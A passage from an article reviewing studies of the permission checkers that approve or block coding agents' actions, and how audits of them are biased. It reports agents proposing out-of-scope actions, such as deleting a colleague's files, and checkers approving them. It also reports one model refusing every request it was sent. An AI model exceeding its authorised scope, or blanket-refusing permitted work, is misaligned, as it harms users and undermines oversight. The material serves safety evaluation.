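| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Each checker judged only its own agent's actions, so the table does not rank them. The verdicts also varied between runs. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's checker twice, it missed 10 the first time and 16 the second.

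They used such resubmissions to change one condition at a time without carrying out the actions. First they tried a stronger model from the same company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the second stage of checking, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, mistaken blocks rose from 23 to 134.

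More context did not reliably help either. Yang and colleagues built a common checking procedure and ran it with nine models on all 143 out-of-scope actions and 84 authorised ones. They added the output of earlier commands, which can show who owns a file or job, and then the current details of each item. With both additions, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

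Most of the failures were due to the answer key. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that were in the key but not in the user's request or the output of earlier commands. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not say so. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

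Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to each request in a sentence. For example, the sentence might allow the agent to delete only files in the development area that belonged to the user alex and the project "auth". It named no individual files, so the checker still had to work out which ones qualified. The table gives the miss rates from the common procedure, pooled across models.

| Information about the items | Original request | Request with rules stated |
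|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 58% | 9% |
| Commands and their outputs | 62% | 2% |
| Commands, outputs and current details | 59% | 1% |

A checker needs both a rule and a fact to recognise these violations. To identify a forbidden cancellation, it must know that the user has ruled out colleagues' jobs and that this job belongs to a colleague, which a command containing only a job number does not show. For job cancellations, stating the rules without the outputs left the miss rate at 60%, about the same as the original 55%. Adding the outputs reduced it to 4%.

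The companies' own checkers improved too. On the recorded actions, stating the rules cut Claude Code's miss rate from 67% to 8%, Qwen Code's from 80% to 20%, and Codex's from 92% to between 20% and 26% in two runs. The rate of mistaken blocks also fell, from between 10% and 42% to 2% or 3%. The rules must have helped the checkers tell authorised from unauthorised actions, because checkers that had only become stricter would have blocked more authorised actions.

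Once the agents had the rules, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. Of the 384 original runs, 91 had ended with an out-of-scope change. The missing sentence had therefore led to both the agents' out-of-scope changes and the checkers' failure to stop them.

### Which errors belong to the instruction

These results change what counts as a blind spot, because a better model cannot fix every miss. If two users send identical requests but want different limits, a checker that sees only the request must give both the same answer. The checkers had the same problem with the driving agent that could not detect ambulances, except that they lacked a rule instead of a fact. Most of the misses in this benchmark were failures of instruction, meaning that the checker had not been given a fact or rule it needed.

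Resubmitting an action that the checker wrongly allowed can show the cause of the error. If the checker blocks the action once someone states the rule, the instruction was incomplete. If it blocks the action only when it is also shown an earlier output, the developer had withheld a necessary fact. If it still allows the action with both, the fault lies in the model or in how the product turns the model's assessment into a decision.

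Codex had a fault of this last kind. Its checker rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. With the rules stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. In 15 of the 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. The checker approved these actions despite rating them as poorly authorised, because the likely damage seemed modest.

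The improvement from stating the rules is a best case. Yang and colleagues took the rules from the answer key, so the checkers received the complete, correct standard they were marked against. Real users will forget exceptions or describe them badly, and the study did not test partial or mistaken rules. AmPermBench also deliberately leaves out limits, so 132 out of 143 does not indicate how often this happens in ordinary work. Most of the real misses that Anthropic examined in March, where the checker mistook a loosely related request for consent, were failures to apply a rule it already had.

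### Whether the checker should have asked

A good objection to blaming the instruction is that a careful colleague, if told to delete old experiment files, would ask whose files to delete. A checker can do something similar by blocking the action until the user clarifies the request. On this view, the checker's mistake was to approve the action without good evidence of permission, even though it could not have known the rule.

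Agents can ask for clarification, but how often they do depends on the model and the software around it. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji and colleagues found that agents asked in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. The same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex and in 10.5% inside another program, OpenCode. Agents asked more often when the request left the target unclear, but hardly more often when a mistake would affect many people.

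Asking about everything would bring back the tired user. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose reliability after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, 60% of them after 45 requests, and 20% after 65 or more. When all 125 test actions were referred to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% of them when only 64% of the actions were referred. The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to real people, but it shows how extra requests can make a system less safe.

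The kind of question a checker asks probably matters as much as how many it asks. The answer to "Should I delete only your files, or everyone's?" gives the checker a missing rule that it can apply to every later deletion in the task, while "Approve this command?" only produces one more click. Yang and colleagues recommend asking for clarification when the limits are uncertain, but they did not measure how often a checker would need to ask or how carefully people would answer.

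### How the reference judgment biases an audit

An auditor has to choose what counts as the right answer, and each option distorts the results in its own way.

| Reference judgment | Common mistake | Likely effect on the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ordinary clicks | Approving danger without reading | Hides false approvals and makes correct blocks look like errors |
| People warned to expect danger | Refusing harmless actions | Exaggerates false approvals |
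| LLM judge | Following its own idea of risk, or sharing the checker's errors | Shifts the count in either direction and hides shared errors |
| Answer key | Enforcing unstated rules, or accepting only one solution | Exaggerates false approvals |

Anthropic's experiment shows how much clicks can distort an audit. An auditor who treated the testers' decisions as correct would conclude that the checker missed 6 of the 143 commands that testers refused (4%) and wrongly blocked 800 of the 910 that they approved (88%). In fact, all 1,053 commands were dangerous, so the checker's real miss rate was 11% and all 800 of those blocks were correct.

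An LLM judge's verdicts depend on its instructions. Turan had a language model label 125 agent actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Agreement among the reviewers, measured by Fleiss' κ, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. A checker that allowed exactly those 87 actions would have no false approvals by the pragmatic reviewer's labels but at least 42 by the cautious reviewer's. The majority verdict matched Turan's own labels 74% of the time. Because the reviewers were simulated, the figures do not show how much people would disagree.

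A judge can also share weaknesses with the model under test, as Llama 405B may have done when it judged the attacks on Llama-Nemotron. Human labels for a sample can reveal some of these errors if the labelers have time to examine each case. Ji and colleagues had a person check 100 of their LLM judge's labels for runs in which the agent had not acted. The person agreed with 85 and found seven too unclear to label.

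Answer keys give the same verdict every time, which makes them useful for comparing two versions of a checker. Their errors come from the people who wrote them. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their key includes only one safe action per task and may mark a defensible alternative as wrong. Yang and colleagues' key classified a dry run and two attempts to restart nonexistent services as out of scope, although none of the three actions changed anything.

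An auditor can reduce these biases by marking the same recorded actions against more than one reference and sending the disagreements to people who have the relevant facts and enough time. Yang and colleagues also recommend that anyone who reports a miss rate describe the labelling standard, the limits stated in the request, and the information the checker had. Without those details, a reader could not tell that miss rates of 67% and 8% came from the same checker judging the same 24 actions.
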